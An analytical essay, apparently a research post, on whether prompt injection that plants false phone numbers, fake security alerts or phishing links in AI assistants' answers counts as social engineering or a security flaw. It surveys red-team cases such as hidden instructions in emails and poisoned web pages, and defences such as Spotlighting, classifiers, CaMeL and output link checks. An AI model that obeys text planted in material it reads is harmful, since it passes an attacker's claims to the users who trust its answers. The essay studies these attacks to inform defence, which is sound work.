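Some evidence counts against the idea that people believe anything an AI tells them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults identical information labelled as either AI search or ordinary search. On average, people trusted it less when it was labelled as AI search. The study covered topics such as gun control and vaccines and measured stated trust, so the result may not carry over to someone in a hurry to rebook a flight.

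In the same experiment, adding reference links raised trust just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they worked. Together with Pew's figures, this suggests that links often reassure people who never open them. The links a company presents as the user's chance to check may therefore mostly make checking feel unnecessary.

When Consumer NZ complained that an AI Overview had presented a scammer's email address as genuine, a Google spokesperson said people "can easily visit links to learn more". But the writer was already using Google to check the address. He was suspicious and had searched for it to find out whether other people had reported it, which is sensible practice. The AI Overview's answer was that Google itself used the address for security alerts, with a small-print notice at the bottom that AI responses may include mistakes. He settled the matter by asking Google's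 media office, which most people can't do.

A defender of the argument can accept all this and still reply that not checking is a choice, just as people who sign contracts without reading them are still bound. This reply has some force for a large payment, which is worth a minute's care, but less for ordinary use of an assistant. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 90% of the statements in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking. A user who verified all of it would be doing the search by hand and would not need the assistant.

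### Warnings and training

If people don't check an assistant's advice on their own, a company can warn them or teach them to check. A warning would considerably strengthen the social engineering argument, because a user who knew the risk and acted anyway would bear more of the responsibility.

General warnings that an AI can make mistakes have little effect. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to wrong AI answers and found the weakest and most mixed effects for these warnings. In one of the studies, such a warning made no difference to whether medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 across 378 ratings of advice and stayed high regardless of the disclaimer.

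Warnings work better when they interrupt people. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of CVs, with an AI agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Of the participants who saw a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every response and 25% of those who got an alert that stopped their work when the agent produced something suspicious. The paper gives two sets of group sizes, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the order is plausible.

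Even the best warning left three-quarters of people unaware of the attack. It also depended on the software identifying suspicious output, and a company that can do that could often withhold the output instead. The warning helped most where checking was easy. In a web search task, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from about 10% to 50%, while in a travel-booking task it rose from about 8% to only 15%. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign that someone was looking after their safety.

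What a warning says also matters. Blanchard and colleagues found it more promising to tell people where a system tends to fail than to remind them that it can fail. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for judging an AI's answer about a document. People relied on the answer more when they saw an AI-written explanation and less when they saw the relevant source passages. The passages gave them something to compare the answer with, which the explanation did not.

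The closest evidence on training concerns phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, which Ho, Mirian and colleagues presented in May 2025, analysed an eight-month randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. The hospital system sent ten different fake phishing messages to more than 19,500 employees. Employees who clicked a link saw a training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error page. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%.

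The choice of message mattered far more. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, 1.82% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. More than half of all employees clicked on at least one link during the trial, so a person who seems careful one month may not yet have received a message that would persuade them.

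Ho and colleagues found that over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but this may be because conscientious people are more likely to finish lessons. Rozema and Davis also report that training is ineffective in a large reproduction, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025).

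An email from a stranger gives people a reason to be suspicious. Li and colleagues point out that someone who has given an agent a job asks whether the job is done instead of whether the message is safe. Training should therefore protect users less well against advice they requested, though nobody appears to have tested this directly.

The San Diego researchers recommend that organisations focus on technical measures, such as password managers that work only on the correct website. Phishing is clearly social engineering, yet the remedy they recommend is software that works the same way whether or not the user believes the fraudster.

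### Deciding on the attacker's evidence

The third premise requires the user's decision to be both free and checkable. His decision is free in the sense that nobody forces him to text the shortcode. But he does it to release a parcel that doesn't exist, and he never agreed to pay a stranger for nothing. He consented only to the act as he understood it, and that understanding was based on false information from the fraudster.

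A user who checks further may still find only evidence supplied by the fraudster. A traveller who searches for a planted airline number may find it again on a university's website, where the same people put it. If she rings it, someone answers in the airline's name. After such a call, Marcia Hannon received a form with the Swiss logo on it. Each item looks like fresh confirmation, but they all come from one source. A user can usefully check a decision only if they can reach evidence the attacker did not write, with effort that fits the stakes, and have a reason to look for it.

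A good objection to this is that every victim of a confidence trick bases their decision on evidence the trickster supplied. If that alone made the fraud a system failure, the telephone company would be at fault for every lying caller, which nobody believes.

The difference lies in what the product does to the evidence. A telephone carries the caller's voice along with anything suspicious in it. An email program shows the sender's address, the clumsy wording and the odd blank space at the bottom. A summary replaces all of these with a clean sentence. A human visitor would probably have left the crude airline support pages that Alice Woodard found. An assistant can take the number from such a page and leave behind everything that made the page look wrong. A user who then fails to notice anything has failed partly because the product removed what there was to notice. (Whether the assistant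 also adds credibility of its own is a further question.)

The comparison with ordinary search also weakens here. Search results are a poor defence against fraud, as years of false phone numbers showed, but each result displays a web address and the user chooses among them. An assistant makes that choice for the user and may show only the outcome.

The third premise is also wrong to treat deceiving a person and a failure of the system as alternatives, since an event can be both. For example, Microsoft rates a false address bar in Windows as an important vulnerability because it deceives the person looking at it.

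### A deceived model and a deceived user

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (11 March 2026) develops the company's view of prompt injection as social engineering of the model. Crude commands planted in web pages have become less effective as models have improved, and the attacks that work best now resemble confidence tricks. Outside researchers reported one example, an email written like routine office correspondence. It claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to collect an employee's details and submit them to an outside system. The attack worked half the time in testing.

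OpenAI explains that filters usually miss attacks of this quality because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company therefore tries to limit what a deceived model can do. It compares the model to a customer service agent who can issue refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to the agent, so a sensible employer caps the refunds and has other systems flag suspicious messages.

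OpenAI combines this with a standard method called source-sink analysis. The source is the attacker's way of influencing the system, such as an email. The sink is an ability that becomes dangerous if an attacker controls it, such as sending data to a third party or following a link. An attack needs both, so a defender who can't block the source can guard the sink. For example, if ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in a conversation to an outside address, a safeguard either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. OpenAI says it aims to prevent dangerous actions from happening "silently or without appropriate safeguards".

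This works well for stolen data but doesn't fully cover advice. In the shortcode example, the source is the fraudster's message, but the assistant has no sink because it can't send texts. The user has that dangerous ability. Nothing happens silently either, since he types the text himself. Asking him to confirm would mean asking the person the attack has already deceived.

The refund story has three parties: the company, its agent and the lying customer. Bad advice involves a fourth, the person who receives it. Suppose the liar persuades the agent that the company's complaints line has a new number, and the agent gives that number to the next honest caller. A cap on refunds would not protect that caller. The company would presumably want its agents to read numbers from its own directory, and it would be strange for the company to tell the caller he had been free to check.

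In its November 2025 explanation of prompt injection, OpenAI treats a manipulated recommendation as a successful attack. Text hidden in an advertisement makes a flat-hunting assistant recommend a worse listing, and OpenAI presents this example alongside an attack that leaks bank statements. In the same article, OpenAI offers bounties for attacks that could expose users' data, but the bad recommendation doesn't expose any.

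Li and colleagues describe such attacks as having two stages, in which the attacker manipulates the agent and the agent's output then misleads its user. Either stage can occur without the other. EchoLeak deceived Copilot into leaking files and didn't need the user to believe anything. If an assistant accurately reports that an unknown sender wants a text sent to a shortcode, the assistant has not been fooled, but the user may still believe the sender's story. The Gemini email demonstration was designed to deceive both the assistant and the user.

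Calling either stage social engineering describes the attacker's method but doesn't settle who should prevent the attack. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use the term accurately, but OpenAI uses it to explain why it must build stronger limits around its models, while Anthropic's bounty rules use it for a category of reports that the programme doesn't accept.

Responsibility is better judged by who could have stopped each deception. Only the assistant's maker can do much to stop the first, in which the attacker's text misleads the model, because users can't retrain the model and often can't see that text. Responsibility for the second, in which the answer misleads the user, is shared, because the maker decides how the answer presents its source and the user decides how much care to take before acting. Legal fault may be divided differently.

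### The shortcode three ways

Suppose first that the assistant shows the source: "This message is from an unknown number. The sender asks you to text a word to a shortcode to release a parcel, and gives no price." The user has the clues he would have had from the message itself, and perhaps one more. If he sends the text, a stranger has deceived him in the ordinary way, and the argument that his decision makes it social engineering succeeds. The source's place in the sentence matters. A small link after the advice would count as showing the source under a looser definition, but few people would open it, and it might make the advice more convincing.

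In the second version, the assistant hides the source and writes, "Text this word to this number to release your parcel." The user doesn't know that anyone is asking him for anything. He could easily check the original message, which is on the same phone. If the message openly made the false claim, he would read the same story again, but he would also see who sent it. If a hidden instruction produced the advice, the visible message might not mention a shortcode at all, and the mismatch would be a strong sign of trouble. The hidden instruction is therefore easier to expose than the plain lie if he looks. The evidence suggests that he probably won't, because the assistant's answer gives him no reason to. The argument fails here because it relies on a check that the assistant's wording has made seem pointless.

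The third version adds a warning to the second. Whether that makes the user's decision an informed one depends on the wording. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer the assistant gives, so it gives the user no information about this one. A company that relied on it would be claiming that users had made an informed decision without having informed them. A specific warning could read: "This request comes from the sender of the message, whom I can't identify. Texts to this kind of number may cost money. Check with the parcel company first." A user who reads that and sends the text anyway has made the decision that the argument describes. Many users would not read it, and the phishing trial suggests that a good enough story would persuade some of those who did.

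## Does the assistant lend its own authority to the attacker?

A fraudster can already send emails, buy advertisements and build websites, so if he works to get his words into an assistant's answer, he presumably gains something those channels don't offer. According to the argument from borrowed trust, he gains the assistant's credibility, because people trust an assistant they chose to use more than a page or sender they have never heard of. An outsider's words appear in the answer only if the assistant includes them. The attacker is therefore using something controlled by the company that runs the assistant, which is a security problem for the company even though the user makes the final decision.

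Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* makes this case at length, using attacks that two researchers at the security company demonstrated on Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT. They hid instructions in an email or a shared document. When the user later asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon, the assistant built a fake Amazon checkout page, with fields for a password and card details, and presented the link as its answer. The researchers chose the fields in advance but didn't need to know what the user would ask for.

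When an attacker controls an assistant's answer, the user is waiting for that answer and it appears to come from the assistant, whereas an ordinary phishing message arrives unsolicited from a sender the recipient can check.

Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bug reports, told Radware that the report didn't show how the attack differed from others that persuade a victim to open a malicious file. Microsoft passed the report to its product team. The attack later stopped working on both companies' products, so something had changed at OpenAI too.

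### How much credibility there is to borrow

Radware tested software, not people, so its demonstrations don't show that users believe an assistant more readily than a stranger. In an experiment, Li and Aral even found that Americans trusted identical information less when it carried an AI label. But they compared AI search with ordinary search, whereas a fraudster without the assistant would have to rely on an unsolicited email or a crude web page. The argument requires only that users find the assistant more credible than those.

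The assistant plausibly lends its authority to the attacker for many users, but not for all. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), summaries that stressed benefits significantly shifted attitudes only among people whose general trust in AI was above a certain level. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people to pick the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. Quality affected their choices, but they also favoured answers that were clear and easy to act on. A phone number with an instruction to ring it is very much that kind of answer. The fraudster may therefore benefit partly from the answer's clear form, which the assistant supplies whatever the user thinks of AI.

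### The confused deputy

David C adapted his term for a language model, "confusable deputy", from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, recorded statistics in a protected directory, so the operating system let it write files there. Users had no such permission, but they could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the protected directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

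Every check worked as designed. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler using the authority of two parties, with no way to specify to the operating system whose authority applied to each file. He recommended a design called capabilities, in which a user passes the compiler a file's name together with their own permission to write to it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would then have had no such permission to pass on.

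The idea carries over easily to AI agents, as Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) argues, because an agent may have permission to send emails or change files. When an assistant only produces words, it is harder to say what authority the attacker misuses.

Credibility is one kind of authority the assistant might lend. Researchers who study how people use information call it cognitive authority, which *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes as the extent to which users believe they can trust information. Users grant this authority and can withhold it, whereas the operating system granted the compiler's permission, and the billing records were lost regardless of what anyone believed.

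Access to the screen is a better candidate for the authority the assistant lends. A stranger can send an email, but he can't write in the panel where Gemini's summaries appear, just as Tymshare's users couldn't write in the protected directory. In the Gemini demonstration, the hidden instruction got Gemini to write there for him. Write access to that panel is an ordinary technical permission. Google controls it, and the attacker has used it even if the user doesn't believe the warning. The access is useful to him because users trust what appears there.

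The comparison works less well for a poisoned phone number. Google wants AI Overviews to take facts from web pages, so a page owner whose "fact" turns up in an answer has used the feature in the normal way. The equivalent at Tymshare would be a user giving the compiler a program that contained a wrong phone number. The compiled program would display the wrong number, but nobody would have misused the compiler's authority. An assistant lends more of its own authority if it adds, unprompted by the page, that the number is official.

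### How security teams treat borrowed trust on the web

Cross-site scripting, a related problem, has affected websites for decades. An attacker gets code into a page on a site the visitor trusts, for example by posting a comment that the site fails to make harmless. The visitor's browser runs the code as if it were the site's own, so the code can do whatever the site could do, such as read the visitor's account. Google offers a standard reward of $20,000 for such a flaw on its most sensitive sites. It normally pays nothing for a script that runs on a domain it reserves for untrusted material, or for one that a blogger puts on their own Blogger site. The script could be identical in all these cases, but the reward depends on whether it runs under an identity that gives it access to something.

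A spoofed address bar better supports the argument from borrowed trust, because the flaw by itself gives the attacker no data. The browser displays a bank's address on a fraudster's page, and the user believes it and types in a password. Chromium nevertheless rates complete control over the displayed address as High severity, the same level as a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts as any site. Mondoo's *CVE 2026 13842* lists a recent example in Chrome for iOS, which Chromium rated High although it scores only 4.3 out of 10 under the standard formula. Such flaws are common. *Address Bar Spoofing in Modern Browsers* (Ismael and Abdullah, 2025) reports more than 70, which led to security improvements in over 15 browsers.

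The address bar gets this treatment because users have little else to rely on. Chromium rates spoofs of most other parts of the browser's interface as Low. The general test in Chromium's security FAQ is whether criminals are already using the spoof to trick people, or whether it would mislead a "reasonable and prudent" user into making a wrong security decision or taking an action with real security consequences.

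An open redirect is a link that begins with a trusted address and forwards the visitor to a hostile one. Someone who inspects the link sees Google's name and clicks. Google's *Open redirectors* explains that the company won't file a bug for a redirect alone. Google considers a link's preview an unreliable guide, and its bounty rules describe the address bar as the only reliable one. The address bar shows the hostile address once the visitor arrives.

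HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, also normally rejects open redirects. Its list of ineligible findings includes "content spoofing and text injection issues", which let someone put their own words on another person's page. This precedent counts against the argument from borrowed trust. Long before AI summaries, the industry knew that strangers' words could appear in trusted places, and it usually didn't call this a vulnerability unless the person reporting it could demonstrate a clear security impact.

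These refusals rest partly on the claim that attackers could fool people in other ways. In a mailing-list debate about Google's redirects, Michal Zalewski wrote that removing them would leave many comparable ways to do so. Marsh Ray (2011), in *Re: Google open redirect*, called that reasoning "subtly fallacious". Google has continued to use it. A complaint on its cloud security forum, *share google returns http 200 for head but 301 for get*, quotes Google's reply declining a report on the grounds that fixing flaws that only help social engineering doesn't significantly reduce users' overall vulnerability to it.

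The claim is sound when the attacker's substitutes are about as good. A fraudster who loses one disguised link can easily find another. It is harder to think of a substitute for a warning inside the user's own email assistant, so how much credibility the assistant adds matters a lot.

A fraudulent result in ordinary search is the hardest case to call a vulnerability. The closest written rule concerns Safe Browsing, the service that warns Chrome users about dangerous sites. Google expects the service to miss some malicious sites, and Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* doesn't count a site as a security bug if the service hasn't listed it yet. It does count a listed site that gets past the warning.

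### Where the two attacks fit

A summary manipulated by hidden instructions has a similar cause to cross-site scripting, because the assistant follows the attacker's text when it should only summarise it. But an injected script can take data by itself, whereas a false warning in a summary has no effect until someone believes it. In that respect, the summary resembles a spoofed address bar, although the address bar is more important.

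A closer parallel is a phishing message from April 2025, revealed by the software developer Nick Johnson, that took the form of a Google security alert. Crouse (2025), in *Fake Google Security Alert Hides a Phishing Scam*, reports that it passed DKIM, a check that an email comes from the domain it names. The attackers had given an app a very long name containing their message, and Google's system copied the name into an alert. Google restricted app names in response, according to IT Brew's *Google restricts app-name parameters in response to ‘sophisticated’ phishing attack* (2025), and said it had closed "this avenue for abuse".

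The attackers had added only words, and the recipient still had to act on them. Google used the word "abuse" in its reply, so the case doesn't establish that this was a vulnerability. But Google changed its software to keep strangers' text out of its alerts rather than rely on users' judgment.

Chrome's rules for AI features, by contrast, in effect deny that the assistant lends the attacker anything. Chromium does not treat misleading model output as a vulnerability, and it counts an outsider's control over that output as a security issue only if someone can demonstrate further harm to a user. It also reasons that web pages can already supply links, so getting a user to follow one through an AI feature "does not add a new attack surface". This is correct about which pages the user can reach, but it overlooks that the assistant appears to be recommending the link.

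Chromium is more cautious elsewhere. Its *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tells developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output, so the browser's own code must handle that output as untrustworthy. For human readers, the guidelines recommend obvious signs that a model produced the text, along with information about the source of its inputs. Without such signs, the user takes text that the browser handles as untrustworthy to be the assistant's own.

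A poisoned phone number gets into an assistant's answer in much the same way as a fraudulent result gets into a search engine's listings. The system finds a bad page and displays what is on it. For the user, though, the number works like an open redirect, because a source she trusts sends her to an attacker. Google tolerates open redirects because users can check the address bar to see where they have landed, but a phone call has no equivalent check. A traveller who dials the number sees the number she expects on her screen, and the person who answers gives the airline's name.

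Securitum's *Security bug in Google Hangouts Chat desktop application* describes a redirect flaw in a Google program that had no address bar. A link could send the user from inside the chat program to a fake Google login page. The researcher who found the flaw shared Google's low opinion of redirect reports in general, but he considered this one serious because the user had no independent way to tell where they were. Google fixed it and paid him $7,500. According to a later update, the size of the payment reflected the possibility of running code on the user's computer, so it doesn't show what Google would pay for the missing address bar alone. The researcher's reasoning still applies to a phone call, where the user also has no address bar to check.

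### What a summary removes

A search for an airline's phone number used to produce a list of pages, each with a name and a web address, and the pages often disagreed. If the airline's own site gave one number and an unfamiliar site gave another, the reader could see that something was wrong. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) describes how generative search combines this list into a single answer, so the system decides which sources count and how to present them. A reader can't easily recover the list with a separate search, because the 100 websites that OpenAI's search drew on most overlapped by only about a quarter with those in ordinary Google results.

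Disagreement between sources is probably the most valuable information a user loses when the assistant gives a single answer, because it helps even a reader who knows nothing about the sources. In Aurascape's tests, the assistant gave a correct phone number even though its sources also contained scam numbers. A user who saw only the answer would have had no hint of the conflict, whether the assistant chose the correct number or a scam number.

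When an assistant repeats a web page's text without naming the page, the text can seem to be the assistant's own. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, describes web pages with instructions that made ChatGPT add a false account alert to its summary. The alert had a working link and no label showing that it came from the page. In another version, the page got ChatGPT to display a QR code. A user who scanned it would open the attacker's site on a phone without seeing its address on the computer, where a browser or password manager might have flagged it.

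OpenAI first marked Permiso's report as not reproducible. It classed a revised version as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. The duplicate label shows that someone else had already reported the problem, but not how OpenAI classified that earlier report.

An assistant's summary hides the bad formatting of a crude scam page, but it also removes the stolen logo and professional design of a polished one. Chromium's research found that familiarity and visual cues such as logos matter more to users than whether something appears in the browser's own part of the screen. A summary may therefore protect someone from a well-made imitation of an airline's site, but it may also make a page of bare text look respectable, so fraudsters who target assistants can skip the design work.

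### Citations, disclaimers and vouching

The first reply to the argument from borrowed trust is that assistants can restore some of the information they remove. When Łajewska and Balog showed participants explanations such as the sources of an answer, the participants chose the better answer more often. Naming the source in the sentence itself helps most, since few users open links. But a citation doesn't restore the competing results, and the source's name may mislead. Some of the planted airline numbers were on hacked university websites, which many readers would consider more reliable than a travel forum.

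Attribution also needs a place the attacker can't write to. The Register's *Chrome dev explains how modern browsers make secure UI just about impossible* (2017) recalls a version of Internet Explorer that gave almost the whole screen to web pages. Eric Lawrence, who worked on it at Microsoft, said it had "no reliable trustworthy pixels". A colleague built a fake PayPal site that looked perfect, including the security indicators. If a language model writes its own source labels, an attacker who controls the answer may be able to write the labels too.

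Companies can also reply that their assistants openly warn users about possible mistakes, so nobody should treat an answer as authoritative. That is a fair reply to a complaint about a wrong opening time. It is less relevant to an attack, because a warning about mistakes doesn't prepare users for an answer written by someone other than the assistant, as in the Gemini demonstration.

A harder objection to answer is that the company doesn't vouch for everything its assistant says. If it did, it would be answerable for every sentence, including summaries of other people's opinions. It would have to refuse most questions or check each claim by hand, and users would lose a useful product because some answers are dangerous.

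But a company can be responsible for correctly identifying who is speaking without being responsible for what they say. The address bar already works this way. It is meant to show which site the user is on, not whether that site is honest. Google's bounty rules apply a similar standard to services such as Google Translate, which display other people's pages under a Google address. Google doesn't treat that as a flaw, because it thinks the value of the service outweighs the risk, but it expects the service to "unambiguously label third-party content". Under the same standard, an assistant would have to tell users accurately whose claim they are reading. Figueroa made a similar recommendation after the Gemini demonstration, advising providers to separate AI-generated text visually from quoted material.

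### A false number with and without the assistant's backing

Suppose an assistant answers a traveller's question with "A document on a university's website lists this as the Emirates reservations number." The number is false, but the assistant has described its source correctly. It still lends the number a little authority, since a user may reasonably assume that it chose the best document available. The fraudster took most of the trust from the university by breaking into its website, which is clearly a security failure, but the university's rather than the assistant's.

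If the assistant writes "The Emirates reservations number is" and then gives the false number, it is making the claim itself. The fraudster gains the backing of a product the traveller chose, which his page could never have given him, and the company could have prevented this by wording the answer differently. The argument from borrowed trust is therefore strong here, but it does not show a security breach, because nobody made the assistant depart from its task and the company never promised to check the number. Google's category of abuse risk fits better.

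Users have less reason for doubt when the number appears in what looks like the company's own security alert. A traveller who reads a flat statement about Emirates may suspect that the assistant got it wrong, but a Gmail user who reads in Google's panel that their password has been compromised has little reason to suspect that an outsider wrote it, because Google is the party that would know. The objection about vouching has almost no force here, since Google can be responsible for statements that appear to come from Google about the user's own Google account without being responsible for every sentence about airlines. It could also check those statements, since its account systems presumably record the alerts they issue. Of the three answers, this is the one where the attacker most clearly uses the platform's authority. If Gemini had written "The sender of this email claims that your password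 has been compromised and asks you to call this number", the user would have seen an ordinary suspicious email.

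## What protecting the advice would take

An assistant's maker can search a stranger's text for hidden instructions, mark it as untrusted, limit what the model may do after reading it, and check the answer before displaying it. Most published defences were designed to stop an assistant from leaking data or taking an unwanted action, so they protect its advice less well.

### Marking and detecting hidden instructions

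Microsoft described its defences in July 2025, in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. One of them, Spotlighting, helps the model tell outside text from the user's request. In its simplest form, software puts a random marker before and after the outside text, and the model has standing instructions to obey nothing between the markers. A second form inserts a special character between the words of the text, and a third encodes all of it in a format that the model can decode but that doesn't look like a request. Either change to the text would make the white-on-white order in the Gemini email demonstration easier for a model to recognise as part of the email.

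Microsoft also uses a classifier called Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques in several languages. If the classifier flags text, the application can block it. Microsoft calls both defences probabilistic, meaning that they make attacks less likely to succeed but may miss a given one. It prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee by design that a given attack fails even if the model follows the injected instructions. For example, after a researcher showed that an attacker could leak data through an image's address, Microsoft blocked that route entirely, and it has also blocked certain untrusted links.

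Those guarantees cover the ways data can leave. The assistant can give the user a false phone number without any data leaving, so only the probabilistic defences protect the user from it.

Google relies on detection too. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini warns the user when it finds suspicious content, and may leave out that content or refuse to use any of the material. Google describes the same measures for Gemini in Workspace, where a single malicious email can stop Gemini from summarizing the whole batch. Leaving out the attacker's text protects the user better than showing it with a warning, because the user never reads the false alert. But Gemini has to detect the text first, and neither company gives a detection success rate.

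### Tests in which the answer is the target

Many tests of these defences measure whether an attacker can make an agent send money or leak a file. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on the answer itself. A quarter of the attacks tried to insert a phishing link. The rest tried to insert advertising, tell the user that their access had run out, or fake a system failure. The researchers ran the attacks on 13 sets of ordinary tasks, such as answering questions from a document or summarising news, mostly with a small open model. They pooled the results for the four goals, so there is no separate figure for phishing links.

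Without a defence, a plain instruction in the document succeeded 56% of the time on average. A defence that removes suspicious passages from the text reduced this to 11%, with no loss of quality on harmless documents. But when the researchers had another model repeatedly rewrite each attack based on how the defence reacted, the success rate against that defence rose to 86%. A model trained specifically to resist injection limited the success rate of these improved attacks to 21%, but its average score on harmless tasks fell from 74% to 58%.

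On one set of questions, the plain instruction worked 70% of the time on GPT-5, 83% on Gemini 3 Pro and 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures are a poor guide to current products. The effect of rewriting the attacks probably matters more, because a fraudster can rewrite them too. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks with fixed attacks can create a false sense of security.

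*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector with the best results on these attacks, built by some of the same researchers. The detector starts from the model's output and uses attention weights, which measure how strongly the model drew on each part of its input, to find the few passages that most influenced the answer. A second model then compares those passages with the user's request and a written list of rules. One rule flags text that sends the user to an outside source, and another flags text made to look like a system message. Together, these two rules describe the Gemini email attack quite well.

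On six sets of long documents, plain instructions succeeded 11% to 86% of the time without the detector and 0% to 6% of the time with it. Attacks designed to also fool the second model succeeded 3% to 9% of the time, but the researchers tried these only on coding tasks.

Each check took about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend reserving it for risky actions, such as running a command. A company that followed this recommendation might never check an answer containing a phone number, because displaying a number isn't usually considered an action. The rules for agents also leave a gap, because instructions in an email from Alice don't count as an injection if the user asked the agent to read her email. This exemption lets people delegate work by email, but taken literally, it would also cover a fraudster's email that the user asked the agent to read.

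Detectors also make mistakes on harmless text. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two unrelated, harmless questions in one prompt. Training against injection raised one model's refusal rate for the second question from 4% to 90%, apparently because the attacks in its training data tended to come late in the prompt. Adding a single word common in attacks also raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%.

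### Why limits on actions leave the words unprotected

Like OpenAI, some researchers assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and try to limit the damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. In one, the agent has to plan all its actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send the boss one email. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add another action, but it can change the entire body of the email.

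In CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, the agent turns the user's request into a short program, and software tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go. According to Wang and colleagues, CaMeL's email policy requires that the recipients come from the user and that every recipient have permission to read the contents. A phishing advertisement in the body of an email breaks neither requirement. Wang and colleagues conclude that such policies can't stop an attack that leaves the flow of data unchanged.

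The Gemini email summary is an extreme case of this problem. The email's text is supposed to influence the summary, and the user is allowed to see it, so a system that tracks the data detects no violation.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that an agent's output should pose no risk further on, such as a harmful answer to the user. One of their designs achieves this by restricting the form of the output. To find invoices in a set of files, a separate model reads each file and can return only "yes" or "no". An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice but can't pass a sentence to the next stage. A useful summary needs more than one word, but a phone number is short and has a fixed form, so software could handle it separately from the rest of the answer.

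### Why detectors miss planted facts

Geng and colleagues also tested source poisoning by planting false answers in the text the model retrieved. The planted answers succeeded 81% of the time without a defence. With seven of the eight defences, they succeeded between 44% and 82% of the time. The eighth defence reduced this to 1% but also blocked every harmless question in the test.

As in the tests described earlier, the detectors had no command to recognise. A page with a false Emirates number can be identical to a genuine page except for the digits. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites one attack that needed only 13 planted words. It also cites a test in which several common filters, including one that looks for unnatural wording, caught none of the manipulations that worked through meaning alone.

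Software can recognise a false number only with evidence from outside the page, such as a record of who owns the number. Marking the page as untrusted doesn't supply that evidence, because the genuine page would be marked the same way.

### Checking links before display

A check on the finished answer can use outside evidence. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) took 70 answers that directly cited a malicious site, ten from each of seven AI search products. When they asked a language model to review the answers, 64 remained high-risk. Adding a tool that examined each link's web address, domain records and page code reduced that number to 12.

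In one case, a search product presented a malicious site as the official Chinese website of the messaging app Line. The language model's review didn't flag it, but the link tool did, and the revised answer sent the user to the Google and Apple app stores instead.

The tool also wrongly flagged 368 of the 1,069 links in the test. Luo and colleagues describe this as 34% of the harmless links, but the 1,069 includes malicious links, so the true share must have been higher. The test was small and dates from early 2025, and a better detector would presumably make fewer mistakes. Phone numbers would be harder to check this way, because software can't inspect the person who answers a call as it can a web page.

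### A filter on a million questions

Even an accurate filter can block more good answers than bad ones if attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose people ask an assistant a million questions about how to contact companies, and 0.5% of the answers contain a planted number. A filter that catches 95% of the planted numbers and wrongly blocks 1% of the good answers would block 4,750 bad answers and 9,950 good ones.

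| | Planted numbers | Good numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Blocked | 4,750 | 9,950 |
| Shown | 250 | 985,050 |

About two-thirds of the blocked answers are good. If planted numbers were ten times rarer, the filter would block 475 of them and 9,995 good answers, so about 95% of the blocked answers would be good.

The filter may still be worthwhile. It blocks about two good answers for every planted number it stops, so it does more good than harm if showing a planted number is, on average, more than about twice as harmful as withholding a good answer. A user who gets no number can usually find the airline's website in a few minutes, while the man who answered Marcia Hannon's call tried to take $4,500.

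The assumed error rates are optimistic compared with published results. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) combined input screening, source ranking and output checking in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. This reduced the success rate of attacks on three older models from 71.4% to 11.3%, but it also flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. At that rate, a filter would block 47,760 good answers in the example. Their attacks also used instructions, which are easier to detect than false facts. The detector mentioned at the start, which caught 0.7% of false passages, would stop only 35 of the 5,000 planted numbers.

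A fraudster can also ask the assistant the same questions and keep changing his pages until his number appears. The filter would then catch a smaller share of future attacks than the 95% it caught in the past. A vendor also could not treat each of the 250 missed numbers as a bug, because it knew when it released the filter that some would get through. Such a filter is a defence-in-depth feature, however useful it is.

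### Showing only verified numbers

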